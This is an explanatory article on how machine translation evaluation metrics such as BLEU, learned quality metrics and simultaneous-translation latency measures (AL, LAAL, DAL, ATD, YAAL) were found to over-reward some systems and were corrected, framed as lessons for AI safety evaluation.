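# How Research Communities Notice and Repair Exploited Evaluation Metrics: Machine Translation and Its Lessons for AI Safety Evaluation

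## How translation systems are scored and what it means to exploit a score

In machine translation, a computer converts text or speech from one language into another. A sentence usually has many acceptable translations, so researchers can't grade a system's output against a fixed answer key, and human judges are slow and expensive. Researchers therefore rely on evaluation metrics, which are formulas or models that give a system's output a numerical score. These scores influence which methods researchers pursue and which systems companies deploy. For more than twenty years, some systems have received better scores than their translation quality or speed justified, and researchers have had to find out why and change the metric.

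Exploiting a metric here means scoring better than real performance warrants because of a flaw in the metric, whether or not anyone intended it. People who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour also depend on scores, usually with less human judgement to check them against, so the history of translation metrics is relevant to their work.

### Overlap with a reference

*BLEU*, a 2002 paper by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, described the metric that set the pattern, a "bilingual evaluation understudy" for human judges. Human evaluation could take weeks or months, while developers changed their systems daily and needed to know which changes helped. BLEU counts the word sequences that a system's output shares with one or more reference translations, which usually come from a human translator.

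The count covers sequences of one, two, three and four words, known as n-grams. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the system's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A naive count fails at once. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", the output "the the the the the the the" gets seven words out of seven. BLEU therefore clips the count: a word earns credit only as often as it appears in a single reference, which brings the score down to 2/7. Very short output is still a problem, because the two words "of the" can match a long reference perfectly. A brevity penalty (BP) deals with that case:

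BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the system's output over the whole test set and r is the reference length. For example, invented precisions of 0.60, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15 have a geometric mean of about 0.31. If the system wrote 900 words where the references have 1,000, the penalty is about 0.89 and BLEU is about 0.28, which most papers would print as 28. Output longer than the reference needs no separate penalty because surplus words already lower the precisions. Clipping and the brevity penalty both repair exploits that BLEU's inventors found by thinking through their own formula.

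BLEU also marks down good translations whose wording differs from the references. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference has "economy of East Asia". Papineni and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that the effect cancels out over a large test set because the metric treats all systems alike. That assumption holds as long as the metric's errors affect the compared systems equally, and exploitation is the case where they don't.

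### Learned metrics and quality estimation

Since about 2020, researchers have increasingly used learned metrics, which are neural models trained on past human ratings to predict translation quality. BLEURT and COMET are early examples. Unlike BLEU, both can recognise a correct paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. However, *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) points out that anyone can trace a BLEU score back to the matching words, whereas a learned metric may have picked up biases from its training data that are hard to diagnose.

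Some learned metrics, called quality estimation (QE) models, score a translation against the source text, without a reference. A QE model can therefore score any sentence at any time, including while a system is still selecting its output.

Large language models have recently taken over part of this work. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper from the company Cohere, reports that two established learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, no longer correlate well with human evaluation. It instead uses a general-purpose model to judge translations without references. The judge may not need to be very large. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found that open models with under 30 billion parameters agreed with human rankings of systems better than traditional neural metrics did.

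References themselves have changed. WMT (2026), the field's main annual conference, expected to supply references for only some language pairs in its 2026 task on automatic evaluation. Those references were machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed.

### Human evaluation

All of these metrics stand in for human judgement, which takes several forms. In the simplest, Direct Assessment, a rater gives each translation a score from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained annotator marks each faulty span, assigns it a category from a hierarchy of error types and grades its severity. The usual scheme subtracts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, so a passage with one major and two minor errors scores −7. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) presented MQM annotations of more than 100,000 segments by professional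 translators who could see the whole document, and found that crowd workers' ratings correlated poorly with these annotations.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an MQM annotation can cost about ten times as much as a single rating. It proposes a compromise, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark minor and major errors without categorizing them, then give an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. To test ESA, the researchers repeated part of a 2023 evaluation of English–German systems under both protocols. ESA and the repeated MQM each put 94.9% of the 78 system pairs in the same order as the original MQM campaign. Annotators are evidently much better at ranking systems than at measuring how good each one is, since the new MQM annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment on the same translations where the original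 ones had marked 3.37.

The protocol is still changing. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) showed annotators several translations of the same document side by side. With three translations on the screen, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and annotators agreed more closely. In that condition, a professional human translation into Japanese scored 81.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.2. Closeness to a human reference is a weaker guide to quality once systems translate about as well as the person who wrote the reference.

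### Testing the metric

Researchers check a metric by asking whether it ranks systems as a trusted yardstick does, usually human ratings. They call this meta-evaluation, and the simplest measure is pairwise accuracy:

pairwise accuracy = (system pairs that the metric and the yardstick order the same way) ÷ (all system pairs)

Suppose annotators rank three systems X, Y, Z and a metric ranks them Y, X, Z. The metric orders two of the three pairs correctly, an accuracy of 67%, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing.

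In 2021, Kocmi and colleagues applied the measure to 3,344 pairs of systems that bilingual raters had judged for Microsoft. COMET agreed with the raters on 83.4% of pairs, a QE version of COMET on 83.2%, and BLEU on 74.6%. Many of those pairs were nearly tied, so the raters' ranking of them may have been due to chance. On the 1,717 pairs with a statistically significant human preference, COMET agreed with the raters on 96.5% and BLEU on 88.2%.

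These figures are good, but they cover only how well a metric scores the systems in the sample. A metric can rank ordinary systems accurately and still give an inaccurate score to a system whose developers used that metric to build it.

### Why speed needs its own score

Simultaneous translation begins while the speaker is still talking. Waiting improves quality because a German sentence may keep its verb until the end, and a system that translates earlier has to predict the verb. *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation* (Polák, 2023) describes how developers therefore look for the best translation within a given delay. A quality score alone would favour a system that waits for the speaker to finish, even though its translation would no longer be simultaneous.

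Evaluators record how much of the source the system had received when it wrote each word of output. If 2.4 seconds of speech had arrived when the system wrote the third word, that word's delay is 2.4 seconds. A latency metric combines these delays into one number. The best-known, Average Lagging, estimates how far the system runs behind an ideal translator that keeps pace with the speaker. Some versions count only the speech the system waited for. Others add computing time, which comes closer to the delay a listener experiences but depends on the hardware.

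Most research uses short-form evaluation, on audio already cut into sentences. Long-form evaluation tries to reproduce the conditions of a real speech, which arrives as continuous audio. Because the common latency formulas work sentence by sentence, evaluators of long-form systems first have to divide the output into sentences that match the reference, and this step introduces errors of its own.

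### A competition year

Much of what the field knows about its metrics comes from shared tasks, which are recurring competitions in which teams run their systems on the same unseen data and organisers evaluate the results. The two most important series here are WMT (the Conference on Machine Translation) and IWSLT (the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation). WMT started as a workshop in 2006 and has run every year since. IWSLT hosts the main competition in simultaneous speech translation.

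For its 2026 general translation task, WMT (2026) settled most of the rules in February, released the test documents on 18 June and closed submissions on 2 July, giving teams two weeks with the test material. Teams wrote papers describing their systems over the summer while human annotators judged the translations, and the conference met in Budapest on 28 and 29 October, according to the programme of WMT (2026). *In the Blind* (2026) counts 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in that year's release.

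The organisers write the rules with known weaknesses in mind. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, explain that they gathered the most recent texts they could, including news articles from February of that year, so that systems were less likely to have been trained on them. Teams submitted 36 of the 60 systems evaluated, and the organisers collected the other 24 from language models and online services. In 2025 they also sent participants a preliminary ranking based on automatic metrics, which the human ranking later replaced. They dropped the preliminary ranking in 2026.

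A companion task at WMT evaluates the metrics. Entrants submit scores for the same translations, and organisers rank the metrics by how well those scores correlate with human scores. Entrants also run their metrics on challenge sets, examples built to expose errors that a metric fails to penalise.

Simultaneous translation needs tighter control, because a system that holds the complete recording could read ahead. For the first IWSLT competition of this kind, teams submitted their software and the organisers ran it on a test set that no participant had seen. *SIMULEVAL* (Ma, Dousti and colleagues, 2020) describes the toolkit behind the competition. Its server releases the source piece by piece, receives the translation word by word and records each word's delay. Researchers can use these records to recompute a score later under a different formula.

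### Choosing translations with a metric

Translation systems can also use a metric to choose their output. A translation model assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and the standard procedure, beam search, looks for a highly probable one. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compares beam search with methods that generate many candidates and then use a metric to choose among them.

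QE reranking is the simpler method. A QE model scores every candidate and the system outputs the one with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that needs a reference, and since no reference exists at that moment, the candidates serve as references for one another. For candidates y₁ to yₙ and a metric u that rates one translation against another, the method chooses

the candidate h that maximises (1/n) × [u(h, y₁) + u(h, y₂) + … + u(h, yₙ)]

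Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the candidate translation with the highest average similarity to the whole set of samples, as measured by the metric. This assumes that the model's samples approximate the range of translations people might write, so a candidate close to most of them should also be close to an unseen human reference.

An invented example shows how the methods can differ. The model has produced three candidate translations of the French sentence *Il pleut des cordes*, literally "it is raining ropes".

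| Candidate | u against A | u against B | u against C | MBR average | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: It is raining ropes | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| B: It is raining hard | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| C: It is pouring | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

MBR decoding outputs B, which resembles both of the others, while QE reranking outputs C. MBR takes a lot of computation because it compares every candidate with every other. A hundred candidates require about ten thousand comparisons for a single sentence.

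Selection of this kind can produce better translations, so not every use of it is exploitation. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, sampled 1,000 German translations of each English sentence and used BLEURT to choose among them. Professional annotators preferred the selected translations to beam search output, giving them an average MQM penalty of 1.66 points per segment instead of 2.03. The BLEURT score rose from 71.6 to 79.0. But a human translation of the same texts scored only 75.6 on BLEURT, even though the annotators gave it a penalty of just 0.39 points, less than a quarter of the penalty for the selected output. BLEURT's score reflected a real improvement but overstated it enough to rank the machine translation above the human one.

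### Three routes to exploitation

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. The law is usually stated more broadly, as the idea that a measure becomes less informative as people start to aim at it. Freitag and colleagues identify a version specific to translation, in which a system that searches for high-scoring output may find sentences unlike those the metric was designed to score, and a high score for those sentences no longer implies a high human rating.

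Optimizing for a metric affects a translation system in three ways. The slowest is through design choices. A team tries a change, keeps it if the score rises and discards it otherwise, which is how BLEU's inventors meant it to be used. If the metric overrates some property, such as wording close to the most literal translation, the team will keep changes that add that property more often than it should, even if nobody knows of the flaw. A flawed metric can also lead the team to discard real improvements. In the experiment with BLEURT above, BLEU fell from 34.3 to 25.4 while human ratings improved, so a laboratory that watched only BLEU would have rejected the better system. Kocmi and colleagues concluded from their Microsoft data that relying only on BLEU had held back better models and led to bad deployment decisions.

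Selection methods such as QE reranking and MBR decoding apply the pressure sentence by sentence. If the QE model in the French example overrated literal translations and gave "It is raining ropes" 0.90 instead of 0.55, reranking would output it, even if the translation model had assigned it the lowest probability of the three. A larger pool is more likely to contain a candidate that the metric badly overrates. For WMT's 2026 competition, Wu, Troshin and colleagues generated a pool of candidates for each source segment, had language models compare them in pairs, and chose the winner by round-robin vote (*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, 2026). Human annotators then judged the entries, so a flaw peculiar to the language-model judges would not have helped the team in the official ranking, though it would have helped considerably in a ranking by similar judges.

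Training on the metric goes further, because it changes the model. Direct Quality Optimization, a method published in the 2025 *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, adapts a technique for fitting chatbots to human preferences, using a QE model in place of the humans. Human evaluation as well as automatic metrics confirmed the gains in translation quality. A model trained this way favors what the metric scores highly in everything it later translates, even where the metric is wrong. An evaluator who sees only the translations cannot tell that a metric was used in training.

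Ordinary measurement error differs from exploitation because it shrinks as the test set grows. Any test set is a sample, and a system may score well by chance on the sentences selected. Papineni and colleagues estimated this effect by splitting their 500 test sentences into 20 blocks and checking whether the differences between systems persisted across them. An exploited flaw favours the same system on sentence after sentence, so a larger test set only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

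Deliberate cheating, finally, depends on what people knew and did. A team that trains on leaked test answers, or has a person edit the output of a supposedly automatic system, cheats even if the metric has no flaws. Fresh texts and hidden test sets protect against leaks, but they do little against a team that follows every rule and chooses among candidate translations using a metric that overrates some of them.

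## Analysing formulas: latency scores that rewarded long output

Researchers can find some flaws in a metric by reading its formula, before they run a translation system, as BLEU's inventors did with theirs. Latency metrics for simultaneous translation suit this analysis because each is a few lines of arithmetic on a list of delays. Researchers have found faults in them this way since 2018, and some corrections created new faults or left old ones in place.

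### Two ways to average a delay

In the formulas below, T is the length of the source speech in seconds, c is the number of words in the system's output and r is the number of words in the reference. The delay dᵢ is how many seconds of speech the system had received when it wrote its i-th word. The same formulas apply to written input, with T and dᵢ measured in source words instead of seconds.

Cho and Esipova (2016), in *Can neural machine translation do simultaneous translation?*, introduced Average Proportion (AP). It is the average share of the source that had arrived when the system wrote each word:

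AP = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_c) ÷ (c × T)

A system that waits for the whole source scores 1, and one that writes a word for every word it hears scores about 0.5. But the score depends on sentence length. *STACL* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a system that always stays one word behind the speaker. Its AP is 1 on a one-word sentence, 0.75 on a two-word sentence and close to 0.5 on a very long one, although the delay never changes. Because AP is a proportion, it also doesn't give users the delay in words or seconds.

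*STACL* proposed Average Lagging (AL) instead, which compares the system with an ideal translator. That translator writes its first word as the speaker begins and spreads the rest evenly over the speech. No real system could follow this policy, since it would have to write each word before hearing its source. The ideal translator serves only as a baseline. In the version that became standard for speech,

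AL = (1/τ) × the sum, for i from 1 to τ, of [dᵢ − (i − 1) × T/r]

The ideal translator takes T/r seconds per word, so it writes word i at (i − 1) × T/r seconds. The symbol τ (tau) is the position of the first word the system writes after receiving the whole source. AL ignores every word after that one, on the reasoning that the system can then finish without more waiting.

### How a correction for short output came to favour long output

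The 2018 version of AL had c where the formula above has r, so the system's own output length set the pace of the ideal translator. The developers of the SimulEval toolkit, led by a different Ma, found a problem with this when they adapted AL to speech in 2020. A speech system may treat a long pause as the end of the sentence and stop translating. Its output is then short, which slows the ideal translator, and the system appears to overtake it. The SimulEval developers therefore used the reference's length to set the pace.

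Their formula handles short output correctly but fails on long output, as a made-up example shows. The source lasts 10 seconds and the reference has 10 words, so the ideal translator writes one word a second. System A writes one word a second from 3 s to 10 s, then its last two words at the end. Each word that AL counts is 3 seconds behind the ideal, so AL is 3.0 s.

System B conveys the same meaning in twice as many words. It writes two words a second from 3 s, then the last six of its 20 words when the speech ends. It starts no earlier than System A, but its 14th word arrives at 9 s, and the formula compares that with an ideal time of 13 s, three seconds after the speech has ended, even though the reference has no 14th word. The lag for this word is therefore −4 s. Over the 15 words that count, the lags add up to −11 s, so AL is about −0.7 s, which would mean that System B translates ahead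 of the speaker.

Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2022), in *Over-Generation Cannot Be Rewarded*, corrected this with Length-Adaptive Average Lagging (LAAL), which uses whichever of the two lengths is greater:

LAAL = (1/τ) × the sum, for i from 1 to τ, of [dᵢ − (i − 1) × T/max(c, r)]

For System B, the ideal translator now writes a word every half second, and its LAAL is about 2.8 s. System A stays at 3.0 s. System C, also in the table, writes one word a second from 3 s to 7 s and then stops with half the speech untranslated.

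| Metric | A: 10 words | B: 20 words | C: 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| AL, paced by the output (2018) | 3.0 s | 2.8 s | 1.0 s |
| AL, paced by the reference (2020) | 3.0 s | −0.7 s | 3.0 s |
| LAAL (2022) | 3.0 s | 2.8 s | 3.0 s |

The 2018 formula scored System B without serious error. The repair for System C, which was designed for systems that wrote too little, introduced the fault. LAAL handles both systems. System B still has a 0.2 s advantage because it writes its words in pairs, and the second word of each pair counts as half a second closer to the ideal.

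### Over-generation in real systems

Papi and colleagues also showed that the fault affected real systems. In one of their examples, CAAT, a leading system at the time, translated a five-second English sentence into Spanish. CAAT began with "En primer lugar," where the reference has only "Primero,". The two extra words shifted everything after them, so the formula compared each Spanish word with a later word of the ideal translation. AL was 198 ms. When the researchers compared each word with its true counterpart in the ideal translation, the average lag was 846 ms. LAAL gave 707 ms, which is much closer but still too low.

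They then measured how often this happens. On a standard English–Spanish test set, they ran CAAT and two systems that use a wait-k policy, waiting for k steps of input before starting to write. One of the wait-k systems was trained with that policy, while the other was an ordinary offline model that followed it only at test time. The table gives the results for two of the five values of k they tried. The length column shows the average number of words by which the output exceeds the reference.

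| System | k | Length difference (words) | AL (ms) | LAAL (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait-k | 3 | −5.57 | 1,761 | 1,778 |
| Offline wait-k | 3 | +0.48 | 1,522 | 1,682 |
| CAAT | 3 | +1.57 | 735 | 1,018 |
| Wait-k | 5 | −3.82 | 1,970 | 2,001 |
| Offline wait-k | 5 | +0.49 | 1,959 | 2,093 |
| CAAT | 5 | +0.96 | 1,149 | 1,365 |

The correction adds 283 ms to CAAT's latency at k = 3, more than a third of its original score. It adds almost nothing for the trained wait-k system, whose output tends to be too short. CAAT remains the fastest of the three at every setting, so AL had overstated a real lead. The order changes where two systems are close. At k = 5, the offline wait-k model is 11 ms faster than the trained one on AL but 92 ms slower on LAAL. Such margins could matter in competition because IWSLT then used AL to sort entries into low, medium and high latency classes and ranked them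 by BLEU.

In April 2022, two months before Papi and colleagues posted their paper, Polák, Ngoc and colleagues (2022) published the same correction in *CUNI-KIT System for Simultaneous Speech Translation Task at IWSLT 2022*. They reported that one configuration of their own system had an AL of −36 ms. They traced the negative values to sentences in which the output was much longer than the reference, and proposed dividing by the greater of the two lengths. When they made the same configuration wait for two full seconds of speech before its first translation step, AL was still only 358 ms. Neither version would have been competitive, since both scored about 16 on BLEU, against 30 for a slower setting.

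Nobody seems to have exploited AL on purpose, and Polák and colleagues published a correction that made their own system look slower. Papi and colleagues explain that early speech systems wrote at most one word per step, so they could hardly get ahead of the reference before the speaker finished, and AL leaves out nearly everything written after that. The fault began to matter when newer designs wrote several words at once. Simple waiting rules can also produce surplus words. Parcollet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with a SpeechLLM*, point out that a system that must write something for every chunk of audio will produce unnecessary words whenever the speaker hesitates.

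### Counting the time that words take

LAAL corrects for the total length of the output but leaves in place a fault that Google researchers had described three years earlier. In *Thinking Slow about Latency Evaluation for Simultaneous Machine Translation*, Cherry and Foster (2019) noticed that AL counts no time for writing. Time advances only when the system reads another source word, so a system that writes a burst of words between two reads appears to catch up with the speaker.

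They demonstrated this with two systems that translate five source words into five target words. The first reads four words, writes one, reads the last source word and writes the other four. Its AL is 4 words. The second reads four words, writes four, then reads the last source word and writes its final word. Its lags are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, so its AL is 2.2. The second system appears nearly two words faster because AL stops counting once the source has ended, and delaying the last read brings more words with small lags into the average. If the reference also has five words, LAAL is 2.2 as well, because its correction has no effect when the output and reference are the same length.

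Cherry and Foster called the second system "antagonistic" and warned that future systems with flexible schedules might exploit the flaw. Their solution, Differentiable Average Lagging (DAL), charges for every word. It replaces the delay dᵢ with an adjusted delay d′ᵢ:

d′₁ = d₁, and after that d′ᵢ = max(dᵢ, d′ᵢ₋₁ + T/c)

DAL = (1/c) × the sum, for i from 1 to c, of [d′ᵢ − (i − 1) × T/c]

DAL counts each word as taking at least T/c seconds, the pace of an ideal translator who finishes when the speaker does. Both five-word systems get a DAL of 4, and the invented Systems A, B and C all get 3.0 s. When Polák and colleagues' system had an AL of −36 ms, its DAL was 1,435 ms.

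DAL is also differentiable, hence its name, so a system can be trained on it by the usual method. AL's cut-off at τ prevents this, because the method needs a formula that changes smoothly. *Monotonic Infinite Lookback Attention for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2019), which also presents DAL, describes a system with a flexible schedule that is trained to minimise DAL directly. Cherry and Foster compared this system with wait-k systems and found that its latency advantage over them was larger under AL than under DAL. They concluded that AL probably favours any system with a flexible schedule. So the flaw affected scores in practice, even though nobody had trained this system to exploit it.

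The drawback of DAL's consistency is that if a system falls behind early and then catches up, every later word still carries the early delay. A system also gets no credit for running ahead of the ideal pace, and Cherry and Foster call it debatable whether that is desirable. *Better Late Than Never* (Polák, Papi and colleagues, 2025) notes that DAL can also greatly overestimate latency when a system writes many words after the speaker has finished.

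Average Token Delay (ATD) goes further by counting the time it takes to deliver the output. A system that speaks its translation can't start the next phrase until it has finished the last one, so wordy output delays everything after it. *Average Token Delay* (Kano, Sudoh and Nakamura, 2023) illustrates this with two systems translating "I bought a pen." into Japanese. Both translate "I" as soon as they hear it, but one uses a longer phrase than the meaning requires and so delivers the rest of the sentence later. The wordy system still gets the lower AL, 0.8 words compared with 1.6 for the brief one, but its ATD is higher, at 4.1 compared with 3.4.

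ATD is the average time between the end of each output word and the end of the source word matched with it. It matches words by position, so it normally pairs the fifth output word with the fifth source word, but it never pairs an output word with a source word that the system had not yet received. If a stretch of output contains more words than the corresponding stretch of source, the surplus carries over, so later output words are paired with earlier source words and their delays grow. For spoken input, where the metric has no word boundaries to use, it treats every 0.3 seconds of speech as one word.

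Interpreting researchers measure delay by ear-voice span, the time between a source word and the word that translates it. In a longer version of their paper, Kano and colleagues judged the metrics against it. They ran six system variants on 30 English sentences, and a human annotator checked which Japanese words matched which English ones. For text output, the metrics had the following rank correlations with ear-voice span.

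| Metric | Single sentences | Two sentences joined |
|---|---|---|
| AL, paced by the output | 0.568 | 0.246 |
| AL, paced by the reference | 0.602 | 0.257 |
| LAAL | 0.624 | 0.270 |
| DAL | 0.646 | 0.381 |
| ATD | 0.651 | 0.461 |

ATD and DAL perform about equally well on single sentences. ATD does better when one long output can delay the next sentence, the case it was designed for, but the exact figures deserve little weight because there were so few sentences. ATD's results also depend on what counts as a word. When the researchers counted each Japanese character as a word, as SimulEval does, the output looked much longer than it was, and ATD did worse than DAL on single sentences.

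These metrics give different results partly because they rest on different assumptions about the user. AL suits a reader who can take in a burst of text at a glance, while ATD suits a listener who has to hear it word by word. Analysing the formulas can reveal these assumptions but can't show which one to adopt. Researchers still apply LAAL to spoken output. *NaturalFlow* (2026), a paper on speech-to-speech translation, describes LAAL as robust to both under- and over-generation, which is true of total length but not of bursts. The paper also reports the delay between the end of the source speech and the end of the translated speech, which captures some of what LAAL misses.

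### Computing time counted twice

All the scores so far leave out computing time. "Computation-aware" scores include it, but they became implausibly high on long recordings, and Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) set out to explain why in *CA\**. In one test, they made longer recordings by repeating the same audio. Computation-aware LAAL rose from 6.9 seconds on a 25-second recording to 23.5 seconds on a 100-second one, while LAAL without computing time hardly changed.

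The cause was that SimulEval calculated a word's computation-aware delay by adding the system's total computing time so far to the amount of speech received. But a system computes while the speaker is talking, so most of its computing time overlaps with the speech and is counted twice.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the error with a speaker who says "one Mississippi" three times, taking one second each time. The system needs half a second per word and writes two words after each phrase. It should finish its last two words at 3.5 and 4 seconds, because it wrote the earlier words while the speaker was still talking. The faulty calculation instead adds the total processing time so far, 2.5 and 3 seconds, to the three seconds of speech, which gives 5.5 and 6 seconds.

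Their corrected version, CA\*, adds only the computing time since the latest piece of speech arrived, plus any backlog:

delay = speech received + computing time since the latest piece arrived + backlog

new backlog = max(0, old backlog + computing time for the previous piece − length of the latest piece)

In the example, each piece lasts one second and needs one second of computing, so no backlog builds up and the formula gives 3.5 and 4 seconds. The researchers then checked the correction against measured time. They fed a 25-second recording to a running system five times, and on average it finished after 27.0 seconds. The old method estimated that the last word came at 39.6 seconds, while CA\* estimated 26.3.

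This fault made systems look slower than they were, so it gave no system a better absolute score than it deserved. It could still distort comparisons, because it overpenalized systems that computed more. Even on segments averaging five seconds, the old method overstated AL and LAAL by 280 to 356 ms. For comparison, the largest correction that LAAL made to CAAT's score was 283 ms.

Systems that revise their output raise a similar problem, because a word may appear, disappear and return. The evaluation toolkit *Simulstream* (2025) times each word from its last update, which may overstate the delay a user experiences. Timing a word from its first appearance would have the opposite effect and reward guessing. Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues (2026), in *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task*, found that none of the configurations they had tested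 met the two-second limit for the low-latency class. They let the system show tentative words that it could later overwrite, which lowered the measured latency. They also reported how much text the system overwrote, so readers can weigh the lower latency against the revisions.

### Possible exploits and actual ones

A single calculation like the one for System B is enough to prove that an exploit is possible. Anyone can check it in a few minutes because it doesn't depend on a sample of systems or on human raters. Researchers still need the outputs and recorded delays of real systems to find out whether any of them behaves like System B, and whether the flaw changes a ranking.

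In a 2025 paper, Polák, Papi and colleagues, including members of both groups behind the LAAL correction, used such records from IWSLT competitions. They estimated each system's actual delay by matching every translated word to its source word, then checked how often each metric put two systems in the right order. Across 2,259 pairs of systems, AL did so 96% of the time, even though it rewards over-generation, and LAAL did so 99% of the time.

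Fixing a fault in a latency formula does not guarantee that the new formula will rank systems better. ATD repairs a fault that AL still has, but it reached only 93% on the same pairs, while DAL reached 97%. The researchers suspect that ATD scored lower because it uses a fixed 0.3 seconds per word. Their reference measure also records when text appears, not how long a listener needs to hear it, so ATD gets no credit for the delay it was designed to capture.

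The 2,259 pairs also exclude systems that wrote a few words early and most of the translation after the speaker had finished. The researchers had found this pattern in the competition logs and set those systems aside first.

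## Re-analysing competition logs: systems that translated after the speaker had finished

The older latency metrics did well in that comparison because Polák and colleagues had already removed the systems that caused the most trouble. With those systems included, *Better Late Than Never* compares 5,326 pairs, and the five older metrics put only 56% to 74% of them in the right order. The paper's own metric, YAAL (Yet Another Average Lagging), got 96% right. The gap comes from how competition software ends a sentence and from the choice of which words to count.

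### A yardstick built from the logs

The official results of IWSLT's 2023 competition listed five latency metrics that ranked the entries differently, and nobody had tested which to trust. To find out, the researchers gathered SimulEval's logs from IWSLT 2022 and 2023 and kept 206 complete logs of translation from English into German, Japanese and Chinese. Each log covers one system on one test set, and many systems are variants that a single team submitted with different settings.

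Asking people to judge the delay of so many systems would have cost too much, so the researchers built an automatic substitute, which they call true latency. It estimates how long a user waits, on average, for a piece of the speech to appear in the translation. One program lines up a transcript with the audio to find when the speaker finished each word. Another matches the words of the translation with the words of the transcript. If the speaker finishes "house" at 2.1 seconds and the system writes *Haus* at 3.6, the delay is 1.5 seconds. In symbols,

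true latency = the average of [dᵢ − eᵢ] over matched words written before the segment ends

dᵢ is again the amount of speech the system had received when it wrote word i, and eᵢ is the time when the speaker finished the last source word that matches word i. The average excludes output words without a match, so padding a translation does not improve the score.

Measuring true latency requires an accurate transcript and good alignment software, which exist for only a few widely used languages. Researchers will therefore keep using simple formulas. The study measured how often each formula ranks two systems in the same order as true latency does. It compared systems only if they had translated the same test set into the same language.

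After the troublesome systems were excluded, most of the remaining mistakes were in comparisons between teams. Nearly every metric could correctly order two systems from the same team. A developer can therefore use AL fairly safely to choose between two settings of one system, but organisers need to compare systems built by different people in different ways.

### Words that cost nothing

In short-form evaluation, SimulEval signals the end of each pre-cut sentence. The system then writes the rest of its translation, and SimulEval records no further delay. A live system gets no such signal and has to detect the end of the sentence itself while the speaker keeps talking.

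One German translation in the paper ends with *eine gemeinnützige Organisation namens Robin Hood* ("a non-profit organisation called Robin Hood"). The system had reached *eine* when the segment ended, and it wrote the other five words at once. With software that detects sentence endings live, those words would have appeared about half a second later.

The researchers call such words tail words. Their share of the translation grows with the system's latency.

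| Latency of the system | 1–2 s | 2–3 s | 3–4 s | 4–5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail words, average share | 41% | 49% | 63% | 72% |

These are averages over all systems, so ordinary entries also leave much of the translation until the end. The segments last only a few seconds, so a system that runs four seconds behind the speaker can write little before the segment ends. The competition therefore measured the delay of simultaneous translation on segments that systems often translated mostly after the speaker had stopped.

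The older metrics deal with tail words in two ways. AP, DAL and ATD count all of them. AL and LAAL count the first one and ignore the rest. YAAL counts none. It keeps LAAL's formula but stops at the last word written before the source ends:

YAAL = (1/m) × the sum, for i from 1 to m, of [dᵢ − (i − 1) × T/max(c, r)]

where m is the number of words that the system wrote before the end of the segment. The change from LAAL looks tiny, since it removes only one word per sentence from the average, but that word can carry a very large delay.

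### A quick start followed by a long wait

In 66 of the 206 logs, the systems followed a degenerate policy of writing a few words early and leaving most of the sentence until the segment had ended. These logs came from two teams that had arrived at the behaviour independently, so it isn't specific to one design, but they represent far fewer than 66 independent cases.

The researchers suspect that these systems start translating too early. A system outputs an opening before it has received enough of the speech, finds no likely continuation, and stalls until SimulEval signals the end of the segment. The earlier it starts, the more of the translation it tends to leave until then.

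An invented System D shows the effect on the scores. As with System A in the earlier examples, the source lasts 10 seconds and both the reference and the output have 10 words. System D writes its first word at 1 s, its second at 2 s, and the other eight when the speech ends. AL counts three words. The first two are each 1 second behind the ideal translator, and the third is 8 seconds behind because it arrives at 10 s instead of 2 s, so the average is 3.3 s. DAL counts all ten words and gives 6.6 s. YAAL counts only the first two and gives 1.0 s.

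The older metrics therefore gave these systems high latencies, while YAAL gives them low ones. Like YAAL, true latency counts only the words written before the speaker finished, and by that standard the older metrics severely overestimated the delay. They also tended to rank the systems in the wrong order, because a team that sped up the opening of its system's translation left more words for the end and got a worse score.

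A user who had to wait until the end of the sentence for most of the translation might well prefer the older scores. System D's YAAL of 1.0 s is accurate for the two words it covers, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it as the speed of the whole translation. Changing only the formula would have made a group of systems with unfairly high latency scores look like the winners.

### The test that has to accompany YAAL

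Polák and colleagues therefore pair YAAL with a check on how much of the translation arrived in time. If a system stays a fixed distance behind the speaker, its latency determines how much it should have written when the speaker stops:

expected share = (average segment length − YAAL) ÷ average segment length

observed share = words written before the end of the segment ÷ all words written

If the expected share is far above the observed share, the researchers conclude that the system follows the degenerate policy. They set no numerical threshold for the gap.

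System A writes a word every second from 3 s onwards, so it has written seven of its ten words when the segment ends. This matches the 70% predicted from its YAAL of 3.0 s. System D's YAAL of 1.0 s predicts 90%, but it has written only two of its ten words by then. The 70-point gap shows that System D's low YAAL does not reflect how much it wrote after the segment ended.

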